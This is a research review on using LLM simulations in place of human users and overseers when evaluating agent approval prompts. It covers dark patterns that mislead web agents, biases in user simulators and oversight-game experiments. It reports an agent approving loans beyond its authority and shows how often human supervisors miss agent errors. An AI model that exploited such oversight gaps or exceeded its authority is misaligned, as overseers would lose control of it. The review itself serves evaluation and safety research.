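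Fawaz and colleagues also describe a study of app permissions by Groschupp and colleagues, in which a model matched up to 88% of users' decisions. The model's instructions included statements by the users, such as "I am very careful about sharing information". This suggests a short self-description can sometimes be enough for familiar decisions, though Fawaz and colleagues argue that such statements work less well in new situations. The invoice team could build personas from its users' past approvals. But if nearly all of those approvals were for harmless requests, the team would learn little from them about how each user responds to an attack.

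### Phishing emails and cookie banners

The prompt can also reveal what a simulation is testing. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), simulated recipients of an email choose between marking it as phishing, ignoring it, downloading the attachment and clicking the link. The prompt also requires them to justify the choice by referring to red flags and suspicious cues. People reading real email get no such reminder, and they often fall for phishing because they aren't thinking about it. An approval simulation would have the same problem if its prompt included the question "Is this request safe?" The prompt should instead present the approval dialog in the middle of a task and offer only the buttons a user would see.

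*Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested how AI agents respond to cookie banners. When the banner was a plain footer that didn't block the page, GPT-4o accepted cookies in none of ten trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted them in all ten. None of the models accepted a manipulative banner claiming that 97.3% of users chose "full activation". If a team used these agents in place of people, its choice of model would determine whether all or none of the simulated participants accepted the plain banner. The team would also conclude that crude manipulation never works. Newer models may respond differently.

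### Telling a model to be inattentive

If simulated users think too carefully, an obvious remedy is to tell them to think less carefully. Li and colleagues tested this by prompting the model to make quick, intuitive judgments and to care about convenience as well as privacy. The prompt draws on two theories. Bounded rationality is the idea that people decide with limited time, attention and information, and the privacy calculus is the idea that they weigh the risks of sharing data against the benefits.

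Across four models, the prompt raised behaviour scores by 3.1 points and coherence scores by 3.4, but lowered attitude scores by 1.9. The researchers conclude that it made the models' reasoning closer to how people act than to how they say they would act. The gain in behaviour scores is weak evidence for this, because the formula gives larger effects higher scores even when the human effect is small. The prompt may have made the simulated participants more realistic, or it may only have made them more sensitive to every cue.

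The simulated explanations are also inconclusive. When the new prompt replaced the ordinary one, the word "benefit" went from appearing in 13 of 100 explanations to 61 in the shoplifting test, and "convenience" went from 2 of 209 answers to 75 in a test of attitudes. But both words are in the new prompt, so the models may simply have repeated them. The decisions in the shoplifting test changed much less. The share of simulated participants who didn't admit to shoplifting rose from 79% to 90%, even though the new prompt had asked for a more relaxed attitude to privacy.

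Flemings and Annavaram tried a similar approach and found no benefit. When they told Gemini 3 Flash to reason according to bounded rationality, its accuracy in predicting individual choices changed from 40.3% to 40.0%. Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 37.7%. Prompts using the privacy calculus and a theory of how people respond to threats didn't clearly help either. Such prompts may improve predictions of a group's average without improving predictions of individual choices, but neither study shows this.

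Part of Li and colleagues' prompt comes close to stating the expected results: "If a request feels clear, familiar, and low-effort, it's normal to go along". It adds that refusal is natural if something feels vague or unnecessary. A model that follows these instructions will share more when a page looks trustworthy, so the prompt partly produces the result that several of the tests check for. It would be more informative if the simulated users also reproduced human behaviour that doesn't follow from the prompt's wording. For example, some people in *Are You Sure?* trusted an agent more after it displayed warnings. A simulated user whose instructions mention only haste and convenience might or might not do the same.

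The invoice team could also reverse the instructions. If hurried simulated participants favour prompt B and careful ones show no difference, the team has learned only that the answer depends on how hurried real users are, which it would then have to measure. It could adjust the instructions until the simulated approval rate for prompt A matches the rate among people, and then predict the rate for prompt B. This treats the instruction like a statistical parameter fitted to human data. The team would still have to check the prediction with people, since Li and Ji found that choosing a simulation prompt by its fit to a control group usually made estimates of treatment effects worse.

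### Simulated security experts

A company might also want to ask experts which agent actions should require approval. Security professionals are busy and hard to recruit, so the company might be tempted to simulate them. For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. They then gave six models the same questions and had them answer in the role of experts with matching jobs and backgrounds.

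The models' answers rarely matched those of the real experts. Some mismatch was inevitable, because the experts disagreed with one another and six people are too few to represent the profession. But the models also consistently drifted towards moderate answers and generic best practice, while the experts gave varied answers that reflected their own workplaces. For example, an expert who knows that the finance team sends raw invoices every Friday might set a different approval rule from the one in a textbook, and a simulated expert would probably miss this.

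The researchers also compared the models with a published survey of 20 practitioners about security alarms. A measure that compares the overall shape of two sets of answers suggested a close match. Another measure, which penalises errors on rare answers far more heavily, showed large mismatches for most models. For example, if 2% of experts chose an option and a model predicted 10%, the overall shape would change little, but the prediction for that option would be five times too high. Rare answers could matter a great deal when a team decides which unusual actions an agent should never take without permission.

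Finally, the models simulated responses to a series of industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. The simulated answers changed little from year to year and didn't follow the changes in practitioners' answers. They were no closer to the real answers for surveys published before a model's training ended, so there was no sign that the models had memorised the results. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using simulated experts to test draft questionnaires and generate hypotheses, but not to replace real experts. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are several generations old.

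### Do more capable models simulate people better?

On SP-ABCBench, larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. With demographic personas, GPT-4.1 scored 50.4 and GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason changed its score from 60.0 to 59.1. Li and colleagues suggest that capable models reason too well to imitate people's hasty decisions about security. But larger models did better on SimBench, which tested how well models predict groups' answers to surveys and experiments.

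The ranking on SP-ABCBench may be so unstable that it needs no such explanation. The table shows the overall ranks of some of the 12 models with each kind of persona.

| Model | Demographics only | Invented biography | General privacy attitudes | Written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
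| GPT-5-Mini | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

Scores also varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 27 points, so an average over 30 tests has a standard error of about 5 points (27 / √30). Comparisons between models are probably somewhat more precise because every model took the same tests. But a difference of three or four points, such as the one between the small and large OpenAI models, could easily disappear with a different selection of tests. The researchers didn't test for statistical significance because they could have made any difference significant by running more simulations, but more runs would not remove the uncertainty from having only 30 tests.

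The scoring could also hide an advantage of better models. A capable model that correctly predicted a design's small effect would get a lower behaviour score than a weaker model that overreacted. SimBench compares predictions with the actual human distribution, so it avoids this problem. It also covers many more models, with a wider range of ability, which makes an overall trend easier to see.

The two benchmarks also use different tasks. In SimBench, a model mostly estimates what percentage of a group would choose each option, whereas in SP-ABCBench it plays one person at a time. A capable model might correctly estimate that many people ignore privacy policies and still read the policy carefully when it plays a user. *LLM-Auction* (2025) fits this explanation. Models and three professional annotators predicted whether a described user would click on each of 703 advertisements, and stronger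 models agreed with the annotators more often. This shows that stronger models better match human predictions about users, which may differ from what users do.

*PrivacySIM* is harder to reconcile with the idea that more capable models simply simulate people better, because its models all played individual people and were scored against those people's real answers. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 matched 39.3% of answers, and its smaller version matched 38.0%. Missing information may explain this result as much as the models' limits do, since better reasoning can't supply facts about a person that the persona leaves out.

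Neither privacy benchmark includes the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which forecast the effects of economic interventions better than earlier models in Vivalt's study. The invoice team could test the role-play explanation on a current model by asking it to predict what percentage of users will approve the unsafe email under each prompt, and separately having it play those users one by one. If the direct forecast came closer than the role-play to the results of a small human test, that would suggest role-play was causing much of the error.

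## Are agents that operate a website misled by the same designs as people?

Most of the simulations so far gave a model a description or picture of a situation and asked how it would respond. A computer-use agent operates the actual page, so a team could run it on the finished approval dialog. Researchers have compared such agents with people on websites that contain dark patterns. An approval prompt can have some of the same features, such as a pre-ticked "Always allow" box or an Allow button that stands out more than Deny, even if nobody meant to deceive.

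### Similar totals

For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) created 313 tasks on 55 live websites, mostly for shopping, food or travel. A browser extension added one of nine types of dark pattern to a page the shopper had to pass through, then recorded whether the shopper avoided the pattern. The 29 human participants thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 believed the added designs came from the websites.

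The researchers ran five agents on the same tasks. Three ran on Browser Use, an open-source framework that gives a model a screenshot with a labelled box around each element, and a list of those elements from the page's code. The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI received only screenshots. OpenAI's agent often asked for permission, and software answered yes. The table shows how often people and agents avoided the dark patterns.

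| Who did the tasks | Input | All nine types | Preselection | Hidden information | Pop-up ad | Disguised ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Screen, by eye | 67.5% | 44.1% | 17.6% | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | Screenshot and page elements | 68.3% | 36.7% | 8.6% | 100% | 69.0% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshot and page elements | 63.8% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 96.6% | 45.2% |
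| Browser Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot and page elements | 66.0% | 33.3% | 8.6% | 93.1% | 46.7% |
| Anthropic's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot | 62.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| OpenAI's agent, GPT-4o | Screenshot | 63.7% | 24.1% | 14.7% | 65.5% | 83.9% |

People and agents had similar totals and found roughly the same designs difficult. Both nearly always turned down an unwanted offer, even when its button was the most prominent, and usually resisted guilt-inducing wording. Both did badly with preselected options, double negatives and information hidden behind a link.

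The similar totals are weaker evidence than they look, because a crude rule would score about the same. Suppose a program declines every offer, never changes a preselected option, never opens a link for more information, and guesses when buttons are confusing or look alike. It would avoid five of the nine types every time, two half the time, and two never. It would average 67%, within a point of the human figure, but it would be useless for predicting how people respond to a redesign.

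Large errors can also cancel out in a total. OpenAI's agent avoided pop-ups 21 percentage points less often than people did and avoided disguised advertisements 24 points more often. A team testing one dialog would get the full error, with nothing to offset it.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Guo and colleagues found no significant overall difference between people and agents (p = 0.18), but that doesn't show their true rates are the same. To show equivalence, researchers would choose the largest difference they could ignore, say 5 percentage points, and show that the whole range of plausible differences is smaller than that. With about 300 scored tasks each for people and one agent, the margin of error for the difference is about 7.6 percentage points either way, so the study couldn't have shown equivalence within 5 points even if the two observed rates were identical.

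Comparisons on a single pattern are less certain. The reported standard errors imply about 34 human attempts at the preselection tasks and 30 by the Gemini agent. The agent avoided preselection 31 percentage points less often than people did, with an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 51 points. The gap wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for 135 comparisons, which reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. All five agents avoided preselection less often than people did, and their average avoidance rate was 25%. A simulation might therefore exaggerate the danger of a pre-ticked box in an approval prompt.

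The analysis did find a significant interaction between the type of pattern and who did the task (p < 0.001), meaning that the gaps between easy and hard patterns were not the same across people and the five agents. This could reflect differences among the agents more than between agents and people. Either way, an agent's overall result is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular design, and so is another agent's result on that design.

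The participants were also young and well educated, with a median age of 25. Guo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some dark patterns worked better on older or less educated people. If that holds for these designs, an agent that matched the participants perfectly would be misled less often than older users. The researchers suggest that agents can be a useful proxy for the group they tested, but advise checking the results against human data.

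### A larger comparison with a different result

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that dark patterns misled agents much more often than people. They tested 200 people and six agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks on archived copies of real websites. Dark patterns misled people in 31.0% of the generated tasks and agents in 59.6% to 78.5%. On the archived websites, the rates were 33.4% for people and 55.0% to 71.4% for agents. The human rates are close to the 32.5% in Guo and colleagues' study, but most of the agents' rates are about twice as high.

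The difference was especially large for social proof, meaning claims about what other customers do. These claims misled people in 17.7% of the generated tasks and agents in 60.0% to 94.1%. In the other study, both people and agents resisted such claims more than 90% of the time.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Guo and colleagues gave specific instructions, and their social proof messages promoted extras that the shopper hadn't asked for. Cuvin and colleagues included vaguer goals, such as buying "the best" air fryer, where an agent might treat popularity as evidence of quality. Similarly, an agent given a vague instruction may rely on cues in an approval prompt that a person who knows the purpose of the task would ignore.

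### What the agent receives

A person looking at a dialog notices whatever is large, colourful or in a familiar place, and may never read the rest. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three main inputs for agents: screenshots, the page's code, and the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page that browsers produce for assistive software. Small print takes effort for a person to read, but an agent that reads the page's code can read it as easily as a headline.

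Guo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with two input formats and found that the format changed which trap it avoided more often. Given labelled page elements, it avoided 93.1% of pop-ups but only 46.7% of disguised advertisements. Given screenshots alone, it avoided 65.5% of pop-ups and 83.9% of disguised advertisements.

The recordings suggest that the difference between the two agents came at least partly from their input. On the UPS website, the close button on a pop-up was hard to see, but Browser Use had drawn a box around it. On the Starbucks website, the box around a fake checkout button left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. The two agents also had different instructions and tools, which may account for some of the difference.

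Cuvin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by giving one model, GLM-4.5V, different inputs for the same tasks. Dark patterns misled it in 45% of tasks when it received the accessibility tree and in 65% when it received a screenshot with labelled elements. It completed a similar share of tasks with both inputs.

Agents may even respond to changes that people can't see. Ersoy and colleagues varied the code of a subscription pop-up while keeping its appearance almost the same, and varied its appearance while keeping the code similar. Changing only the code made Browser Use 42% less likely to fall for the pop-up and 83% less likely to complete the task. Changing only the appearance didn't affect its susceptibility. But neither did changing both, and the researchers ran each version only three times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A team comparing prompts A and B should still check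 that the agent isn't reacting to a difference in code that no user would notice.

In the invoice case, even a test that gives the agent a screenshot may not show the benefit of placing prompt B's explanation just above the buttons. The agent receives the whole image, but a hurried user may look only at the buttons.

### The same failure for different reasons

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 websites built for the study, each with one dark pattern, to learn why agents and people fail. Both groups had trouble with preselected settings, trick questions and hidden information, but coped well with false urgency and shaming.

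People mostly failed through habit and skimming. Several looked only for text that "jumps out", and one accepted an unnecessary registration because other websites require it. Guo and colleagues' participants similarly described dismissing pop-ups by reflex. That reflex works well when closing the pop-up is the right response, but not when the user has to stop and change a pre-ticked box.

Agents mostly failed because they concentrated on finishing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned a pre-ticked box for sharing data in their reasoning but left it ticked. One agent explained that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". When a website secretly added an extra item to the basket, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted the duplicate and checked out anyway, while 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it. An agent's written reasoning may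 not show the true cause of its behaviour, but the steps the agents skipped are consistent with a focus on finishing the task.

Agents also avoided some traps by accident. GPT-4o passed a test of emotional manipulation, and its stated reason was that it had picked the first reasonably priced item. If a designer moved that item down the list, the agent might fail, and the emotional appeal would seem to have become more effective.

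Giving the agent a persona may not make it fail as a person would. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents with 12 personas based on values or preferences. Without a persona, the agents tended to take the shortest route through a task. Personas changed what the agents looked at and chose, but discounts and advertisements often overrode this influence.

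### A pre-ticked box that both miss

Suppose the invoice prompt includes a pre-ticked box labelled "Always allow this agent to email files to this recipient". The user should untick it, which takes two steps: noticing the box and acting on it. The probability of success is

P(untick) = P(notice) × P(act, given notice).

The table uses invented numbers. In the original design, half of the people notice the box and 80% of those untick it, so 40% of people succeed. The agent always registers the box but also unticks it only 40% of the time, because unticking it isn't part of its task.

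| Design | People who untick the box | Agent runs that untick the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% | 1.00 × 0.40 = 40% |
| Short delay before Allow works | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% | 1.00 × 0.40 = 40% |
| Note that unticking won't block this email | 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% | 1.00 × 0.80 = 80% |

The delay gives hurried people time to notice the box but doesn't help an agent that has already noticed it. The note helps the agent much more, because it removes the conflict between unticking the box and finishing the task. A team that relied on the simulation would choose the note, although the delay would help people more. The team could not have predicted this from the identical failure rates on the original prompt.

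Real people might wait out the delay, so the team would have to test it. For agents, the nearest equivalent to slowing down is probably being allowed to reason more, and Cuvin and colleagues found that this could make them easier to mislead. When they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's limit from 256 to 16,384 reasoning tokens (small units of text), dark patterns misled it in 71.2% of tasks, up from 38.5%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 changed little, from 67.2% at low reasoning effort to 70.2% at high effort.

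One task shows how extra reasoning can backfire. With the small reasoning limit, Gemini dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With the large limit, it also closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a sign that the product might be good and bought the advertised air fryer.

A model's reasoning setting may also be a poor stand-in for human haste. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) repeats a human shopping experiment on default options and social influence with six models, using reasoning settings to represent fast and slow thinking. To justify this use of the settings, it reports that accuracy on letter-counting questions rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with high reasoning. This shows that the setting affects careful calculation, but not that a model with reasoning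 switched off makes the same mistakes as a person in a hurry.

### When a person watches the agent

Tang and colleagues also tested whether people avoid more dark patterns when they supervise an agent. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised a recording of OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They approved the agent's actions by letting the video play and objected by skipping the task. The table shows how often people avoided eight of the 16 patterns.

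| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item added to the basket | 70.0% | 100% |
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Social proof | 100% | 90.9% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvements in ten, no change in four and declines in two. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person's decision changes it by about nine percentage points. The gains for preselected settings and trick questions are large enough to take seriously, but the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

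Supervisors could also succeed more easily, because they could stop the task when something looked odd, while a person working alone had to find the pre-ticked box and clear it. Supervisors often stopped the task without identifying the dark pattern. Every website in the study contained one, so the results can't show how often supervisors would have stopped a harmless task out of the same caution.

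Supervision narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. These reports of mental load come from interviews, so they don't measure how much harder supervision was than doing the task. They do suggest that, with the invoice prompt, a reviewer following the agent's log may overlook whatever the agent overlooked.

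### Later agents

The agents in these comparisons date from 2025, and none used a current model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. When Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, dark patterns misled the smallest model in 43.8% of tasks and the largest in 73.7%.

Weak agents can also seem resistant because they never reach the dark pattern. In the study by Ersoy and colleagues, two of the most capable agents fell for 72.3% and 69.3% of single dark patterns, while Agent-E fell for 12.1%. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents had avoided the pattern but failed the task, and in most of them the agent had got stuck or failed at an earlier step.

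*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, May 2026) has the same problem. Its three small agents fell for deceptive designs in only 2.0% to 23.5% of tasks, but they completed just 6.5% to 43.5%. The agent that completed the most tasks also fell for deceptive designs most often. A team testing an approval prompt with agents should therefore count only the runs that reach the prompt, and report separately how many did.

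*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites recent experiments in which agents were more susceptible than people to designs intended to influence people. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests agents on clean and misleading versions of the same chart, keeping the task, the available actions and the scoring the same. The invoice team could use the same method to test people and agents on matched versions of its prompt and compare how much each group's decisions change.

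## Do simulated users behave like real ones when they work with or supervise an agent?

Besides clicking Allow or Deny, people who supervise an agent give it instructions, answer its questions and object when it goes wrong. In many tests of agents, a user simulator now fills this role, and two studies from 2026 replaced it with people to see what would change. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or an online shop. The user receives written instructions, such as which flight to book, and software later checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state.

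### Easier customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups covered every task, and 31 simulators played the same customers, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. With those simulators, it failed about two fifths less often than it did with people.

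Differences in how people and simulators write may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates up front, so the agent rarely had to work out a missing detail. People sometimes called the agent ridiculous, while simulators more often proposed another approach (19.1% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 8.4% of people's). The researchers counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns across whole conversations, so the figures don't show how a customer reacted to a particular mistake.

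The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator therefore isn't necessarily more realistic because it makes the agent fail more often.

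In the invoice case, the instruction to send only summary totals would stay in the user simulator's prompt throughout the conversation. If the agent asked whether to attach report.csv, the simulator might repeat the restriction and prevent the leak. A real user who set the task twenty minutes earlier might type "yes". A team testing with the simulator could therefore credit its dialog with preventing the leak, when the simulator prevented it because the instruction was still in its prompt.

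### One index for six kinds of similarity

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of its six components compare behaviour: communication style, how much information users give, how they express uncertainty and ask for clarification, and how they react when things go wrong. For each behaviour, if M is the simulator's rate and H the human rate, the score is

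100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

Equal rates give a score of 100. On politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48, and on short messages it scores about 7. The fifth component sorts tasks by difficulty and measures the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the conversations with people's ratings. The index is the plain average of all six. The table shows some of the results, including how closely one group of people matched another.

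| User | Communication | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Gap in agent success | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 points | 71.2 |
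| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 74.6 | 11.7 points | 71.1 |

Of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B have almost the same index score, but Qwen3-235B writes more like a human customer and GPT-4o reacts more like one. The reaction score probably matters more for a test of oversight, but the index doesn't show it separately.

The index also changes little when outcomes differ. A 10-point gap in agent success lowers a simulator's index score by less than two points, yet 10 points is more than the difference between the log and the summary in the invoice experiment. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the components separately.

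More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, except within the GPT series. The researchers also tried to fix the problem with a persona prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, it moved some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in agent success grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one small attempt, but it shows that a simulator can sound more like a customer while predicting the agent's success less accurately.

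### Satisfied customers

After each conversation, people rated the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people for how human the agent seemed (by 1.11 points) and for willingness to use it again (by 0.83 points), on scales with only three to five options. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, although the paper's abstract calls simulated feedback uniformly more positive. Simulated reviewers asked whether they like an approval prompt are likely to rate it more favorably than people would.

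People often disagreed with the database check about whether the agent had succeeded. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The check marked 63.6% of conversations as successes, so people disagreed with it about nearly half of all conversations.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an overly rigid check that doesn't count a different but acceptable solution or a correct refusal as a success. Another possible explanation, which matters more for oversight, is that customers can't see the database and may believe an agent that reports success. The study doesn't separate these explanations, so it can't show how often people overlooked a real failure.

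### Which users the simulator resembles

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model playing the user. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may have seen the benchmark in training, so its behaviour as a customer may not explain the whole gap. Most benchmarks use only one simulator, so they would not reveal such a difference.

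The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 of the tasks, three from each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. This selection set the simulated average at 50%. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, which was close to the simulated average because larger errors at individual levels cancelled out. Where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points.

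Some of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. They chose these tasks based on five simulated runs of each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Fresh simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. Selection is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although that comparison includes only three tasks.

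How closely the simulator matched real users also depended on how they spoke. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with the first group and 33.4% with the second, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

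Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, so part of the gap exists because the agent served some people worse, which a simulated test would have missed. If the invoice dialog lets users type a correction, the team should check that the agent understands corrections from the people who will use it.

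### An overseer told to be vigilant

In τ-bench, the user is a customer. Other researchers have had a model play the agent's supervisor, and the instructions given to that model can decide the result. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a game in which, at each step, the agent either acts alone or asks for oversight, while the human either trusts it or checks. They choose at the same time, and a check changes what happens only if the agent asks. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' payoffs, an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking can't make the human worse off by doing so. This proof doesn't depend on whether a model resembles a person.

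The paper's main experiment used a model in place of the human overseer. It covered 144 tasks, such as giving party guests access to a smart lock when the host hasn't said how long that access should last. Two versions of the same Qwen3 model, with separately trained add-on weights, played the agent and the overseer. After training, the overseer checked 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

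Much of that vigilance came from the set-up. The overseer's prompt listed when to check, starting with "The action is risky or could cause harm". The description of the risky step stated that the user had given no end time. During training, the software penalised violations, whereas a real user may never learn that an approval caused harm. When the agent asked for a check, checking always prevented the violation, but people often check and still miss the problem.

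Before training, the overseer already checked about 85% of risky steps, but also 40% to 50% of safe ones, so training mostly taught it to leave safe steps alone. Overman and Bayati wanted to know whether two models trained separately on a shared reward can learn to coordinate, and found that they can. They leave real overseers to future work. The experiment can't show that an interface makes people vigilant, because the prompt told the overseer when to be vigilant and the researchers never compared two interfaces.

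A loan experiment in *Janus* (2026) shows how much a model's instructions can matter. The paper describes a system that keeps signed records of what agents do and why. The model obeyed the rule about which loans it could approve when its instructions included that rule. When the researchers left the rule out, the model approved three loans outside its authority, and six after they corrected a missing unit in the loan amounts. Three of the six involved no attack. If the invoice team's simulated reviewer has a similar rule in its prompt, its refusals may show only that the model can follow the rule.

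### Overseers with fixed answers

In Guo and colleagues' study of dark patterns, software answered yes to every permission request from OpenAI's agent. The results for that agent therefore describe a user who approves everything, and can't show how often a person would have prevented a mistake when asked for permission.

The loan experiment also included an approver that accepted every request. A separate program refused every loan whose declared details exceeded the agent's authority, 20 in one version of the test and 21 in the other. The researchers note that these refusals follow from how they built the program. The program also paid four loans in one version and three in the other because the declarations understated the requests. A program that checked the log in the invoice case could fail in the same way if the log misdescribed report.csv.

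Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested six designs for permission assistants, which help users decide what an agent may do, in three scenarios with three synthetic responders in place of users. Their system, *Janus*, is unrelated to the signed-records system of the same name. No design was best in every context. They conclude that user input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, that AI support can reduce cognitive load, and that designers must allow for permission fatigue.

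Some of these conclusions depend more than others on how realistic the simulated users are. One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, the simulations showed that such a rule may not fit a later case. This finding depends only on the rule and the case, so it doesn't require a realistic user. Conclusions about cognitive load and fatigue do, because software has no workload of its own and doesn't get tired. A simulation can show how fatigue would affect a design, but finding out how quickly fatigue sets in requires studying people.

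Yan's human experiment shows how a simulated user with a fixed approval rate could mislead a team. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreach they were asked about. Suppose a team used a simulated user with that approval rate to test the design in which people first set standing rules. Those rules sent 199 of 245 overreach actions back to the user and let 15 run automatically. The simulated user would approve about 80 of the 199, so the design would appear to block 61% of overreach, almost the same as asking about every action. With real people, it blocked 39.6%, because those who had set rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. The simulation would miss this because the design changed how people answered, while the simulated user's approval rate was fixed.

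### Testing a system under a stated overseer

Simulations with an assumed overseer can still test a system's logic. A scripted reviewer can test whether clicking Deny stops an email from being sent and whether the agent then tries another way to send it. A simulated overseer who approves everything shows how much harm gets through when nobody reads the approval prompts. The report should present these results as conditional on the overseer's assumed behavior.

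Testing several overseers is more informative than testing one. In the smart-lock task, an unchecked guest list has an 80% chance of giving access to the wrong people, and each such violation carries a 40-point penalty. If the agent asks and the overseer checks with probability q, the chance of a violation is 0.80 × (1 − q), and asking reduces the expected penalty by q × 0.80 × 40 = 32q points. Asking carries its own penalty of 3 points. The table shows the results for overseers who check at different rates. These results are only illustrative because the human rates come from other tasks and every refusal is counted as a successful check.

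| Overseer | Risky steps checked | Chance of a violation | Points saved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated overseer after training | 99.8% | 0.2% | 31.9 |
| Simulated overseer before training | about 85% | 12% | 27.2 |
| People deciding on every action in Yan's study | 59.7% | 32% | 19.1 |
| Anthropic's professional testers | 13.6% | 69% | 4.4 |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 76% | 1.6 |

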